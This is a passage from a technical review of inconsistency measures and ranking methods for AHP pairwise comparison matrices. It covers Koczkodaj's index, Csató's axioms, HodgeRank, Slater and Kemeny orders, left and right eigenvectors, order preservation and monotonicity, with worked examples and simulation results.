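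This axiom conflicts with the condition Obata and Shiraishi proposed for comparing lists of different sizes. If none of the matrices left by omitting one item has a higher index than the full matrix, and their average index equals that of the full matrix, they must all have the same index. But four items with a single wrong judgement contain two consistent triads and two inconsistent ones, so no index that distinguishes consistent from inconsistent triads can satisfy both conditions.

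Csató (2017), in *Characterization of an inconsistency ranking for pairwise comparison matrices*, made the choice explicit by finding axioms that only one ordering of matrices satisfies. Four of them concern triads:

- If two judgements are 1, the triad becomes more inconsistent as the third rises above 1.
- Reversing all the preferences changes nothing.
- If two items are equal, the importance of the third item they are compared with does not matter.
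- Multiplying the judgements for 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 by some number, and that for 1 over 3 by its square, changes nothing.

The last two rules reduce any triad to one in which two judgements are 1 and the third is 1/d. The other two rules then order the triads by how far d is from 1 in either direction. Two further axioms extend the ordering to larger matrices by requiring every matrix to be at least as inconsistent as each of its triads and exactly as inconsistent as one of them. A matrix is therefore as inconsistent as its worst triad, which gives the same ordering as Koczkodaj's index.

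The proof is correct, but the last axiom nearly assumes the conclusion. Someone who thinks that ten bad triads are worse than one will reject it. Csató acknowledges this and says that the result is no argument against using other indices. The part about triads is more persuasive. *Axiomatizations of inconsistency indices for triads* adds the rules about the third item and about scale to Brunelli's six properties, and again only the ordering by d satisfies them all. Most indices already agree on this ordering for three items, so there is little to dispute.

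Pant and colleagues compared the four main systems of axioms and found little overlap. The two most alike, Brunelli and Fedrizzi's and Koczkodaj and Urban's, have three axioms in common. Csató's shares only one with Brunelli and Fedrizzi's. Koczkodaj's index satisfied every system for which they could report a result, but they concluded that nobody can yet say which system or index is best. They suggested that perhaps only indices built from triads deserve consideration, since triads define consistency. That would not narrow the choice much, because the Peláez and Lamata index and the geometric index are averages over triads.

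Axioms help to identify indices that behave absurdly and requirements that cannot be combined. They cannot determine whether one large error is worse than many moderate ones, because that depends on what the analyst wants to do. The worst triad is more useful while the judge can still answer questions, because it points to particular judgements. An average is more informative if the judgements are final and the analyst wants to know their overall error. None of the axioms in these systems sets a limit for acceptable inconsistency.

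### The cost of checking every triad

In *Inconsistency in the analytic hierarchy process under data uncertainties*, Rutka and Smarzewski (2026) raise a practical objection to Koczkodaj's index, which is that the number of triads grows with the cube of the number of items, from 35 for seven items to 84 for nine and 19,600 for fifty. They propose checking only enough triads to include every comparison exactly once. This is possible when the number of items, n, leaves a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 6. It takes n(n − 1)/6 triads, which is 7 for seven items and 12 for nine. For other values of n, some comparisons must appear more than once, so six items, for example, need 6 triads.

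Checking fewer triads saves little, since a computer checks thousands almost instantly, and it can miss large inconsistencies. Suppose there are seven items, and their list of triads includes items 1, 2 and 3 together. The judge prefers 1 to 2 by a factor of 3, 2 to 3 by a factor of 3 and 1 to 3 by a factor of 9, and rates all the other pairs equal. Every triad on the list is consistent, so the reduced index is 0. But the judge has rated item 1 equal to item 4, item 4 equal to item 3, and item 1 nine times as good as item 3, so the full index is 0.89. The reduced index therefore lacks the detection property. It also lacks the relabelling property, because renumbering the items changes which triads the analyst checks.

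The shorter list does make the probabilities easy to calculate. If a judge draws three judgements at random, each uniformly between 0 and 1, the probability that Koczkodaj's index is at most ε is

ε + ½(1 − ε) ln(1 − ε)

At the recommended limit of 1/3, this probability is 19.8 per cent. When the judgements are uniform between 0 and 9, a longer formula by Rutka and Smarzewski gives 12.2 per cent. Triads that share no comparison are independent, so with seven items the probability that the reduced index stays below 1/3 is 0.122 to the seventh power, about one in 2.4 million. The full index checks more triads, so it is at least as hard to pass.

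These figures depend heavily on how the random judge answers. Judgements between 0 and 1 always favour the second item of a pair, and eight ninths of those between 0 and 9 favour the first. A judge with no information should be as likely to answer 1/3 as 3. On the Saaty scale, where the two are equally likely, 445 of the 4,913 possible three-item matrices (9 per cent) meet the limit of 1/3, and 22 per cent meet Saaty's limit.

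Rutka and Smarzewski use the probabilities to set the limit for a group of experts. They lower it until fewer than one expert would be expected to pass, even if all of them answered at random. With three items and judgements between 0 and 9, a limit of 1/3 is low enough for eight experts but not for nine. With seven items, the same limit would be low enough for two million experts.

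## What ranking comes out of cyclic preferences, and does it depend on the method?

If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, whichever item is ranked last has beaten one of the items above it. Every ranking therefore contradicts at least one judgement in each cycle, and methods differ in which judgements they contradict. For example, suppose a judge prefers A to B by a factor of 2, B to C by a factor of 2 and C to A by a factor of 4.

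### The part that weights explain and the part that circulates

Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2010), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, give a way of separating what a ranking can use from what it can't. They call it HodgeRank. On a logarithmic scale, consistent judgements are differences between scores, one score for each item. With logarithms to base 2, the three judgements become 1, 1 and 2. The scores that fit best, in the sense of least squares, are the averages of the logarithms in each row, counting the zero on the diagonal:

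- A: (0 + 1 − 2)/3 = −1/3
- B: (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0
- C: (2 − 1 + 0)/3 = 1/3

The difference between two scores is the part of a judgement that the scores explain. The rest circulates.

| Judgement | Logarithm | Explained | Circulating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| B over C | 1 | −1/3 | 4/3 |
| C over A | 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Sum of squares | 6 | 2/3 | 16/3 |

The circulating part is 4/3 on every comparison. Each item gains as much from the item it beats as it loses to the item that beats it, so this part favours none of them. The two parts are at right angles as vectors, so their sums of squares add up to the total of 6. Circulation accounts for 16/3 of that total, or 89 per cent, which equals Barzilai's relative error.

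Jiang and colleagues point out that exchange rates have the same form as these judgements. If one A buys 2 B, one B buys 2 C and one C buys 4 A, a trader can turn 1 A into 16 A by trading it for B, then C, then A again. No set of prices can explain this profit. The base-2 logarithm of 16 is 4, and the split spreads this 4 evenly over the three trades.

With more items, the circulating part of a judgement is the sum of the logarithms of the triad ratios for the n − 2 triads that contain it, divided by n. Circulation in a complete matrix therefore always comes from triads, but when comparisons are missing it can also arise without them. For example, if four items are compared only in a ring, with each preferred to the next, the preferences are circular even though there is no complete triad. Jiang and colleagues call this harmonic circulation and separate it from circulation around triads.

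They suggest that when the harmonic part is small, only the order of closely ranked items is in doubt. The 4th item would then be reliably better than the 60th, though the 27th might not be better than the 28th. This is a rough guide at best, because the harmonic part of complete data is always zero, even when nine items each win half their comparisons by the same factor, which gives no basis for ranking them.

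Raising 2 to the power of each score and rescaling gives the geometric mean weights, which are 0.260 for A, 0.327 for B and 0.413 for C. The geometric mean method keeps the part of the judgements that the scores explain and discards the part that circulates. In Garuti's example, the judge of three equal bars got the same three weights with a CR of only 0.05, while the circular judgements have a CR of 0.79. For this reason, Jiang and colleagues want the size of the discarded part reported with every ranking, as a "certificate of reliability".

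### Overruling as few judgements as possible

The geometric mean order is C, B, A. It contradicts two of the three judgements, while the order B, C, A contradicts only one. The table compares all six orders. The last column gives the smallest sum of squared errors possible for weights that follow the order, with ties allowed.

| Order, best first | Judgements contradicted | Strength contradicted (sum of logarithms) | Smallest squared error |
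|---|---|---|---|
| C, B, A | A over B, B over C | 2 | 5.33 |
| B, C, A | A over B | 1 | 5.50 |
| C, A, B | B over C | 1 | 5.50 |
| A, B, C | C over A | 2 | 6.00 |
| B, A, C | A over B, C over A | 3 | 6.00 |
| A, C, B | B over C, C over A | 3 | 6.00 |

In a cycle of three items, the geometric mean reverses every judgement whose logarithm is below the average of the three. Here the average is 4/3 in base 2, so the method reverses both judgements of 2 and keeps the direction of the judgement of 4. But the ranking C, B, A fits only slightly better than a tie. Putting B level with C raises the squared error by only 3 per cent, and giving all three items equal weights raises it by 12.5 per cent.

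Another rule picks the order that contradicts the fewest judgements. Maas, Bezembinder and Wakker (1995), in *On solving intransitivities in repeated pairwise choices*, trace it to Slater in 1961. In the example, three orders tie under this rule: B-C-A, C-A-B and A-B-C. The last is the reverse of the geometric mean order. Giving stronger judgements more weight eliminates A-B-C, because it contradicts the judgement of 4, but leaves the other two tied.

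*Incomplete Analytic Hierarchy Process with Minimum Weighted Ordinal Violations* (2019) explains when such ties occur. It calls a cycle ambiguous if two or more of its judgements are equally weak, as in the example. If no cycle is ambiguous and no two cycles share a comparison, the best order is unique, and the analyst finds it by overruling the weakest judgement in each cycle. The proposed method then fits weights by least squares, subject to that order. In simulations it contradicted fewer judgements than the geometric mean or the eigenvector did, but fitted the strengths slightly less well.

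Mikhailov and Siraj's five-item matrix doesn't satisfy those conditions, because its four circles overlap and the four judgements about item 3 are equally strong. Two orders contradict only two judgements each. One is 3, 1, 2, 5, 4 and the other is 1, 2, 5, 4, 3, so item 3 comes either first or last. The geometric mean and the eigenvector both give 1, 2, 3, 5, 4, which places item 3 in the middle and contradicts all four judgements about it.

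Which answer is better depends on what kind of errors the judge makes. If judges misstate strengths, the statistical case for the geometric mean applies. If judges instead sometimes get the direction wrong, with the same probability p for every pair, an order that contradicts k of N judgements produces the observed answers with probability

p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k)

When p is below one half, this is largest for the smallest k, so the order with the fewest contradictions is the most probable. The geometric mean therefore suits someone who needs weights, for example to divide a budget, and who trusts the stated strengths. The fewest-contradictions rule suits someone who needs only an order and has little trust in those strengths. In Mikhailov and Siraj's matrix, the middle position is a sensible estimate of item 3's strength but a poor summary of which items it beats.

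The two approaches can diverge only so far if the second weights contradictions by their logarithms. Moving the top item of a best order to the bottom reverses its position relative to every other item. Since the move can't improve a best order, the logarithms in that item's row must add up to at least zero. By the same argument, those in the bottom item's row add up to at most zero. The geometric mean therefore never ranks the bottom item above the top one. Jiang and colleagues report the corresponding theorem for elections, which Saari and Merlin proved in 2000. It compares the Borda count, which gives candidates points for their positions on each ballot, with the Kemeny rule, which minimises disagreements with the ballots. Apart from this constraint on winners and losers, the two rules can give arbitrarily different orders.

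### What each rule costs to compute

For a complete matrix, the geometric mean method only requires averaging each row. When comparisons are missing, HodgeRank solves a least-squares problem, and the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of items.

Finding the order with the fewest contradictions is much harder. Computer scientists call this the minimum feedback arc set problem on tournaments, and Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy (2006), in *How to rank with few errors*, describe it as ranking chess players with the fewest upsets. Both *Ranking tournaments*, by Alon, and *The Minimum Feedback Arc Set Problem is NP-hard for Tournaments*, by Charbit, Thomassé and Yeo (2007), prove that it is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it in a manageable time for every long list. Deciding whether a particular item can come first in a best order belongs to a class of problems that is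 probably harder still, according to *Determining a Slater Winner is Complete for Parallel Access to NP* (2021). *The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (2026) shows that finding a best order remains hard even when each comparison is the majority verdict of just three ranked lists.

This matters little for a typical AHP matrix. Nine items have 362,880 orders, which a computer can check almost at once. For twenty items, it can find the best order of each of the about one million subsets, starting with the smallest. Jiang and colleagues had larger problems in mind, such as ranking the roughly 17,000 films in a set of ratings released by Netflix. Problems of that size require an approximation. Kenyon-Mathieu and Schudy's method finds an order whose number of upsets is within any chosen percentage of the minimum. It runs in polynomial time, although a smaller percentage takes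 longer.

Maas and colleagues give a simpler shortcut for experiments that present each pair several times. They measure the intensity of a preference by how often the judge repeats it. Starting with the unanimous preferences, they add the others in order of intensity, and after each step they add whatever follows by transitivity. They discard a weaker preference if stronger ones already determine the order of that pair. Applied to strengths instead of repetitions, this procedure accepts C over A first and then either of the two judgements of strength 2, so it too ends with B, C, A or C, A, B. If the unanimous preferences form a cycle, the method stops, and Maas and colleagues advise reconsidering the data.

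### Three methods that can give any order

The methods compared so far have different aims, but even methods that all derive weights from the same ratios can disagree. Tran (2011), in *Pairwise ranking*, studied the eigenvector, the geometric mean and the tropical eigenvector. The tropical eigenvector replaces the sum of the estimates a_ij × w_j in each row of Saaty's equation with the largest of them. The multiple in this modified equation equals the largest geometric mean of the judgements round any cycle. For A, B and C it is the cube root of 16, or 2.52, whose base-2 logarithm is the circulating 4/3. The tropical eigenvector minimises the largest logarithmic error, while the geometric mean minimises the sum of the squared errors.

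For three items, all three methods give the same weights, so they all rank the example C, B, A. For four or more items, any two of the methods can give different rankings, even opposite ones. Tran proved that for any two orders of the items, there is a matrix for which one method returns the first order and the other returns the second.

The split into explained and circulating parts makes the proof for the geometric mean and the tropical eigenvector easy to follow. With three items, preferences can circulate in only one way, which treats all three alike. With four items, there are three independent ways, and a combination of them can leave the geometric mean weights equal while the tropical weights differ. Adjusting such a matrix slightly by the ratios of any consistent set of weights gives the geometric mean the same order as those weights. If the adjustment is small enough, the tropical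 order doesn't change. For the geometric mean and the eigenvector, Tran then raises every entry to a high power, which keeps the geometric mean order and makes the eigenvector order match the tropical one.

The theorem proves that such matrices exist, but not that they are common. Tran also gives a four-item example with mild judgements, the strongest being 1.57.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
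| **1** | 1 | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| **2** | 0.63 | 1 | 1.52 | 0.65 |
| **3** | 1.38 | 0.65 | 1 | 1.57 |
| **4** | 1.45 | 1.52 | 0.63 | 1 |

The matrix has a CI of 0.071 and a CR of 0.08, so it passes Saaty's test, but two of its four triads are circular and the cyclic part makes up 87 per cent of the squared total. The eigenvector and the geometric mean both give the order 3, 4, 1, 2, which contradicts only one of the six judgements, the fewest possible. The tropical eigenvector gives 1, 3, 2, 4, which contradicts four. The eigenvector order matches the tropical one only after the entries are raised to about the 30th power, which turns 1.57 into more than 700,000. The eigenvector and the geometric mean will therefore agree far more often than one might expect from the theorem alone.

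Tran (2012), in *HodgeRank is the limit of Perron Rank*, showed exactly how the three methods are related. Tran raised every entry to the power k, calculated the eigenvector, and took the kth root of each weight. As k grows, the result approaches the tropical eigenvector, if that eigenvector is unique. As k shrinks towards zero, it approaches the geometric mean. Small powers bring all the judgements close to 1, so the eigenvector can be expected to stay close to the geometric mean when the errors are small.

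### Asking which item is worse

The eigenvector method can also disagree with itself. Csató gives an example in which two people judge four items. The first person's judgements are these:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| **2** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **3** | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 9 |
| **4** | 1/9 | 1/5 | 1/9 | 1 |

The second person holds exactly the opposite view, so each entry in their matrix is the reciprocal of the first person's. Item 2 still ranks ahead of item 1 for both people, although reversing every preference should reverse the ranking. The eigenvector weights of items 1 and 2 are 0.324 and 0.350 for the first person, and 0.089 and 0.091 for the second.

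Reversing every judgement means asking how much worse one item is than another, instead of how much better. The eigenvector of the reversed matrix measures how bad each item is, and the reciprocals of its entries can serve as ordinary weights. This eigenvector is called the left eigenvector of the original matrix, and Saaty's is the right eigenvector. Johnson, Beine and Wang pointed out in 1979 that the left one is equally justified, and Bozóki and Csató agree that neither is better in any sense. Both give the same weights if there are three items or the matrix is consistent. For inconsistent matrices with four or more items, the weights usually differ.

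The methods differ because they use different averages. In Saaty's method, an item's weight is proportional to the ordinary average of the estimates a_ij × w_j. With the reciprocals of the left eigenvector, it is proportional to their harmonic mean, which averages the reciprocals and then inverts the result. The harmonic mean is never larger than the ordinary average, and the gap widens as the estimates scatter. In Csató's example, the first person's estimates range from 0.28 to 0.39 for item 1 and from 0.22 to 0.56 for item 2. High estimates have more influence on the ordinary average, which raises item 2, while low estimates have more influence on the harmonic mean. Saaty's method therefore tends to rank items with erratic judgements higher, and the left eigenvector tends to rank them lower.

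The geometric mean doesn't have this problem, because reversing every judgement inverts its weights exactly. It puts item 2 ahead for the first person and item 1 ahead for the second.

### How often do the two eigenvectors disagree?

Johnson, Beine and Wang's original example contains a cycle: item 1 beats item 2, item 2 beats item 4 and item 4 beats item 1. They also found 164 changes of rank in 364 random six-item matrices with a CI below 1, a very loose limit. Dodd, Donegan and McMaster later found a matrix in which the best item changes even though the matrix passes Saaty's test. *Right-left asymmetry of the eigenvector method* (Csató, 2023) added three more examples. The table gives the order for each example and the cyclic share of the squared logarithms.

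| Matrix | CR | Share circulating | Right eigenvector | Left eigenvector | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson, Beine and Wang | 0.33 | 48% | 3, 4, 1, 2 | 3, 1, 4, 2 | 3, 4, 1, 2 |
| Dodd, Donegan and McMaster | 0.08 | 6% | 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 |
| Csató, nearly consistent | 0.0007 | 0.3% | 4, 2, 1, 3 | 4, 2, 3, 1 | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| Csató, nearly equal weights | 0.08 | 99.8% | 3, 5, 1, 4, 2 | 2, 4, 1, 5, 3 | 3, 1, 2, 4, 5 |
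| Csató, unequal weights | 0.099 | 11% | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 | 2, 5, 1, 3, 4 | 5, 2, 1, 3, 4 |

Some of these reversals are harmless. In the nearly consistent matrix, the two items that swap places differ in weight by less than 0.1 per cent, so they could reasonably be called equal. In the matrix with nearly equal weights, the left eigenvector reverses the whole order, but every item has between 19 and 21 per cent of the weight. The preferences in that matrix are almost entirely cyclic, so there is hardly any order to find. Bozóki and Csató note that nobody yet knows whether a complete reversal is possible with four items.

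The last matrix is more troubling because the methods disagree even though the judgements contain no cycle. The right eigenvector gives item 5 about 15 per cent more weight than item 2, while the left eigenvector gives item 2 about 13 per cent more weight than item 5. The left eigenvector ranks item 5 second, although item 5 beats every other item directly. The circulating share is only 11 per cent, so a low share doesn't guarantee that the methods will agree.

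To find out how common such disagreements are, Csató simulated 18 million matrices with four to nine items. For each matrix, the computer drew the items' weights at random between 1 and 9, calculated the true ratios, and moved each ratio by a random amount of up to 1, 2 or 3 steps on the scale. Changes of order generally became more frequent as the CR rose. At a CR of about 0.10, with seven or more items, the average rank correlation between the two orders (Kendall's tau) was about 0.9, so they disagreed on roughly one pair in twenty. That is about one pair among seven items and two among nine.

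An earlier and much smaller simulation by Ishizaka and Lusti, with 2,500 matrices, suggested that disagreement keeps growing with both inconsistency and the number of items. Csató's results support this only in part. For a given CR, the rank correlation hardly changes beyond seven items. The distance between the two sets of weights at first grows almost in proportion to the CR. It then peaks at a CR between 0.22 and 0.4, depending on the number of items, and falls, except with four items, where it keeps rising. Ishizaka and Lusti also concluded that only very close weights change places, which the last matrix in the table contradicts.

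These frequencies apply to judges who have a real order in mind but misstate the ratios. Weights drawn between 1 and 9 are mostly far apart, so the figures probably understate the disagreement for judges whose items are nearly equal or whose preferences are mostly cyclic.

In the same simulation, the geometric mean weights lay almost exactly midway between the two eigenvectors when the CR was below 0.10. This is expected, because the geometric mean of a set of estimates always lies between their harmonic mean and their ordinary average. Csató counts this result as a further argument for the geometric mean, and it is a good one for anyone who must report a single set of weights. Csató also agrees with Johnson, Beine and Wang that inconsistent judgements often don't justify a single ranking, and that an analyst should allow a range of orders, wider when the inconsistency is greater.

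## Does an acceptable ratio mean that the ranking can be trusted?

A CR of 0.10 or less does not make the ranking trustworthy, though many analysts use the ranking on that basis. Matrices with cycles can pass this threshold, and different methods can rank the same items differently. Even if the judgements contain no cycle and the analyst has settled on a method, the weights may misrepresent what the judge said or be far from the truth.

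### Keeping the order of the strengths

In *A critical analysis of the eigenvalue method used to derive priorities* (2008), Bana e Costa and Vansnick proposed a condition of order preservation. Suppose a judge prefers item i to item j and item k to item l, and the first preference is stronger, so that a_ij > a_kl. The weights should then satisfy w_i > w_j and w_k > w_l, which preserves the directions of the preferences, and w_i/w_j > w_k/w_l, which preserves the order of their strengths. They require this only when some set of weights can achieve it.

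One of Bana e Costa and Vansnick's examples has four items and a CR of 0.05. The eigenvector weights are 0.533, 0.287, 0.139 and 0.041. The last column of the table uses the alternative weights they offer, which are 0.48, 0.32, 0.16 and 0.04.

| Preference | Judgement | Ratio of eigenvector weights | Ratio of alternative weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 4 | 9.5 | 13.0 | 12 |
| 2 over 4 | 6.5 | 7.0 | 8 |
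| 3 over 4 | 5 | 3.39 | 4 |
| 1 over 3 | 4 | 3.83 | 3 |
| 2 over 3 | 3 | 2.06 | 2 |
| 1 over 2 | 2.5 | 1.86 | 1.5 |

The judge prefers 3 to 4 more strongly than 1 to 3, but the eigenvector weights reverse the order of these two strengths. The alternative weights keep all six strengths in order but fit the judgements less well, with a sum of squared logarithmic errors 35 per cent above the minimum. Weights of 0.526, 0.288, 0.146 and 0.040 also keep the order, with a sum only about 3 per cent above the minimum. The reversal is therefore small and easy to repair.

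The reversal also occurs when the judgements are whole numbers. In *Optimization Models to Meet the Conditions of Order Preservation*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2024) round them to 9, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The eigenvector and the geometric mean both still reverse the same two strengths, with a CR of 0.04.

In another of Bana e Costa and Vansnick's examples, no weights can satisfy the condition. Among five items, the judge prefers 1 to 3 by a factor of 5, 2 to 4 by 3, 3 to 4 by 3 and 1 to 2 by 2. The condition then requires both

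w_1/w_3 > w_2/w_4 and w_3/w_4 > w_1/w_2

The product of the left sides is w_1/w_4, and so is the product of the right sides. Meeting both requirements would make w_1/w_4 greater than itself, so no set of weights can meet both, even though the CR of the full matrix is only 0.03.

CR can also be high when the strengths of the preferences are ordered consistently. Tu and colleagues give a matrix of five ranked items in which the judge prefers each item to the next by 6, to the one after that by 7, and so on up to 9. Its CR is about 0.26. The real judgements of the four chairs in the brightness experiment are another example, with a CR of 0.14.

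| Matrix | CR | Can any weights keep the strengths in order? | Do the eigenvector weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bana e Costa and Vansnick, five items | 0.03 | No | No |
| Bana e Costa and Vansnick, four items | 0.05 | Yes | No |
| The four chairs | 0.14 | Yes | Yes |
| Tu and colleagues, five items | 0.26 | Yes | Yes |

In these four cases, the matrices that pass Saaty's test violate the condition and the ones that fail it don't. Three of the four are constructed examples, so they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, but they establish that CR and order preservation measure different things. For the chairs, the true ratios given by the inverse square law fall in the same order as the observer's judgements, from 9.7 for A over D down to 1.8 for C over D.

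### Is the condition reasonable?

The main reply is that the condition treats each judgement in isolation. Korhonen (2008), in *Setting “Condition of Order Preservation” Requirements for the Priority Vector Estimate*, returns to the four-item example and works out what the other judgements imply about the two strengths in dispute.

| Preference | Direct judgement | Implied by the other judgements | Geometric mean of all three |
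|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 3 | 4 | 7.5 (through item 2), 1.9 (through item 4) | 3.85 |
| 3 over 4 | 5 | 2.4 (through item 1), 2.2 (through item 2) | 2.95 |

Both indirect estimates for 3 over 4 are less than half the direct judgement. Taken together, the answers suggest that the preference for 1 over 3 is stronger than the preference for 3 over 4, and the eigenvector weights reflect this. Korhonen also shows that the geometric mean breaks the condition in the same place. Bana e Costa and Vansnick accept that their criticism applies to every method without the condition built in, so it gives no reason to prefer one of the two usual methods over the other.

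Garuti Anderlini, Salomon and Spencer González (2008), in *A Systemic Rebuttal to the Criticism of Using the Eigenvector*, call the condition arbitrary once the judgements are inconsistent. They point out that whether it is met can depend on very small differences in the weights. In a further example from the critics, changing one judgement from 7 to 3 restores the order but changes every weight by less than 0.02. They add that a low CR is necessary for good results but not sufficient, and that CR was not designed to detect individual reversals. This is a fair defence of the index, but it abandons the common reading of the 10 per cent rule, that a CR below 0.10 means the ranking can be trusted. Even "necessary" is too strong, because the chairs came out in the right order with a CR of 0.14.

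Bana e Costa and Vansnick's best evidence is an exercise from Saaty's early work, in which judges compared the wealth of seven countries from general knowledge. The CR was 0.08. The judges put the United States at 4 times the Soviet Union and Japan at 3 times France, but the eigenvector weights give ratios of 1.9 and 2.4, which reverses their order. This is one of five such reversals, and Bana e Costa and Vansnick found other weights that avoid all of them. Garuti Anderlini and colleagues reply that the eigenvector weights came very close to the countries' actual shares of gross national product. Weights can thus be accurate without preserving the order of the judged ratios.

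How much a violation matters depends on what the judge meant. A judge who calls one preference "strong" and another "moderate" has stated only which is stronger, since the numbers 5 and 3 come from the analyst's table. If a method reverses that order, its result contradicts the only information the judge gave. A reversal matters less when the judge gives 5 and 4 as rough numerical estimates, because they differ by a factor of 1.25, which is well within ordinary error.

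Tu and colleagues tried to find out how many violations the method causes. They simulated 1,000 nearly consistent matrices at each size by drawing weights between 1 and 9, exaggerating each ratio by up to 20 per cent and rounding to the Saaty scale. Then they compared the usual methods with a procedure that searches for the weights with the fewest violations.

| Items | Pairs of judgements | Violations, eigenvector | Violations, geometric mean | Fewest possible |
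|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1.35 | 1.11 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 45 | 4.79 | 4.06 | 2.68 |
| 7 | 210 | 26.5 | 24.9 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 630 | 73.9 | 72.1 | 46.5 |

About two thirds of the geometric mean's violations came from the judgements themselves, so no weights could have avoided them. The counts also overstate the problem as Bana e Costa and Vansnick defined it, because Tu and colleagues count a violation whenever two equal judgements receive unequal weight ratios. Equal judgements are common when there are 36 judgements on a whole-number scale.

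### What a limit on the worst triad guarantees

Tu and colleagues list Kułakowski among researchers who attribute violations of the condition to inconsistency. A limit on inconsistency can ensure that much of the condition holds, provided the limit applies to every triad rather than to an average.

Suppose no triad in the matrix is out by more than a factor of D. For any two items i and j, each item k gives an estimate of their ratio, a_ik/a_jk, and every one of these estimates lies within a factor of D of the direct judgement a_ij. By the eigenvector equation,

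w_i/w_j = (a_i1 w_1 + … + a_in w_n)/(a_j1 w_1 + … + a_jn w_n)

The right side is a weighted average of the estimates a_ik/a_jk, so w_i/w_j also lies within a factor of D of a_ij. The same is true of the geometric mean, which averages the estimates by multiplication.

The weights therefore keep the direction of every preference stronger than D, and the order of any two strengths if one is more than D² times the other. In the four-item example, D is 2.31 and the weakest preference is 2.5, so the weights keep every direction. The order of the strengths is not guaranteed, because D² is 5.3 and no two strengths differ by that factor. Koczkodaj and Szwarc's limit of 1/3 sets D at 1.5, which guarantees the direction of every whole-number preference and the order of any two strengths that differ by a factor of more than 2.25.

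CR gives much weaker protection. With seven items, a matrix can pass the 10 per cent rule while one of its triads is out by a factor of more than 9, the strongest preference on the scale, so the argument from triads then protects no direction. The eigenvector equation still protects the strongest preferences. In row i, λmax w_i is the sum of w_i, a_ij w_j and other positive terms, so

(λmax − 1) × w_i > a_ij × w_j

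A seven-item matrix that passes Saaty's consistency test has a λmax of at most 7.79, so the weight w_i must exceed w_j whenever the judge prefers i to j by a factor of 7, 8 or 9. The inequality does not guarantee this order for weaker preferences.

### When a better judgement lowers an item

If a judge revises the comparison between items 1 and 2 in favour of item 1, item 1 should not fall in the ranking, and its share of the total weight should not shrink. Csató and Petróczy (2021), in *On the monotonicity of the eigenvector method*, call these requirements rank monotonicity and weight monotonicity.

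The geometric mean meets both conditions. Raising a_12 increases the product of the entries in row 1, lowers the product for row 2 through the reciprocal entry, and leaves the other rows unchanged. Item 1's weight therefore rises relative to that of every other item.

With the eigenvector method, raising a judgement in an item's favour can put that item behind another and reduce its share of the weight. In Csató and Petróczy's six-item example, item 1 starts slightly ahead of item 5. Raising the judgement of item 1 against item 2 from 0.3 to 0.5 puts item 5 ahead and reduces item 1's share. This happens partly because the judge rates item 5 four times as good as item 1. Four times item 1's weight is therefore included in the sum that determines item 5's weight, so evidence in favour of item 1 also benefits item 5. Csató and Petróczy concede that the loss of share is harder to explain, because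 every weight depends on all the others. The judgements in this example are very inconsistent, with a CR of about 0.4.

To measure how often this happens, they generated random matrices from the Saaty scale, 10 million at each size from five to eight items and 5 million each for nine and ten. In each matrix they raised every judgement above the diagonal, one at a time, to the next value on the scale. An item lost its place to another in 0.47 per cent of the matrices with five items, rising to 1.05 per cent with ten. An item lost weight in fewer than 0.1 per cent at every size. Neither problem can occur with three items, because the eigenvector and the geometric mean coincide. A check of every possible four-item matrix also found no cases.

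A low CR does help here. As CR rose, so did the risk that an item would lose a place after a judgement in its favour was increased, almost in proportion. Csató and Petróczy found no such case with a CI below 0.2, a range that includes every matrix satisfying the 10 per cent rule. Theory supports this, because near a consistent matrix the eigenvector behaves like the geometric mean, so a small increase in a judgement must help the item it favours.

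The simulations are less reassuring for long lists than for short ones, because random judgements about nine or ten items almost never come close to being consistent. In a larger run of 100 million matrices at each size, only 207,424 of the nine-item matrices had a CR below 0.5. Very few can have been below 0.10, so finding no violations there is weak evidence that none occur. The clearest practical risk is in sport, where the results may be circular and no judge can revise them. Csató and Petróczy consider the eigenvector questionable for such data, since a team could gain from playing worse.

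### Making every preference stronger

A ranking may also depend on how strongly the analyst codes the preferences. In *Ranking stability under uniform preference intensification in pairwise comparison matrices*, Calvo and Mazurek (2026) raise every entry of a matrix to the same power. This strengthens or weakens all the preferences together, but it doesn't reverse any of them or create or break ties.

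The geometric mean ranking never changes, because each unscaled weight is raised to that power too. The eigenvector method adds the entries in a row, so a higher power gives the strongest preferences more influence. In a five-item example, item 5 beats items 2, 3 and 4 but loses to item 1, and all the other pairs tie. If a win counts as 2, the eigenvector method ranks item 5 first, with a weight of 0.262 against 0.241 for item 1. If a win counts as 9, item 1 comes first, with 0.424 against 0.319.

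Calvo and Mazurek then generated 5,000 random patterns at each size. Each pair was equally likely to be a win, a tie or a loss. They coded every win as 2, calculated CR, and checked whether the eigenvector ranking changed when they recoded the wins as each whole number from 3 to 9.

| Items | Share with CR below 0.10 | Ranking changed, CR below 0.10 | Ranking changed, CR of 0.10 or more | First place changed, all matrices |
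|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 60.2% | 0% | 12.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 59.5% | 26.5% | 50.7% | 6.8% |
| 6 | 61.1% | 52.3% | 74.3% | 10.6% |
| 7 | 63.7% | 77.6% | 83.1% | 12.1% |
| 8 | 69.4% | 88.1% | 90.7% | 13.9% |
| 9 | 72.5% | 94.2% | 95.2% | 15.5% |

At four items, passing the 10 per cent rule removes the problem. At nine it makes almost no difference.

The figure of 94.2 per cent doesn't describe human judges, because the computer's preferences weren't based on any underlying order. Of its nine-item patterns, 72.5 per cent passed the test only because every win was coded as 2, a weak preference. The CR results also apply only to that first coding. Recoding the wins as 9 multiplies the squared logarithms of the judgements by about ten, so many of the recoded matrices would fail the test.

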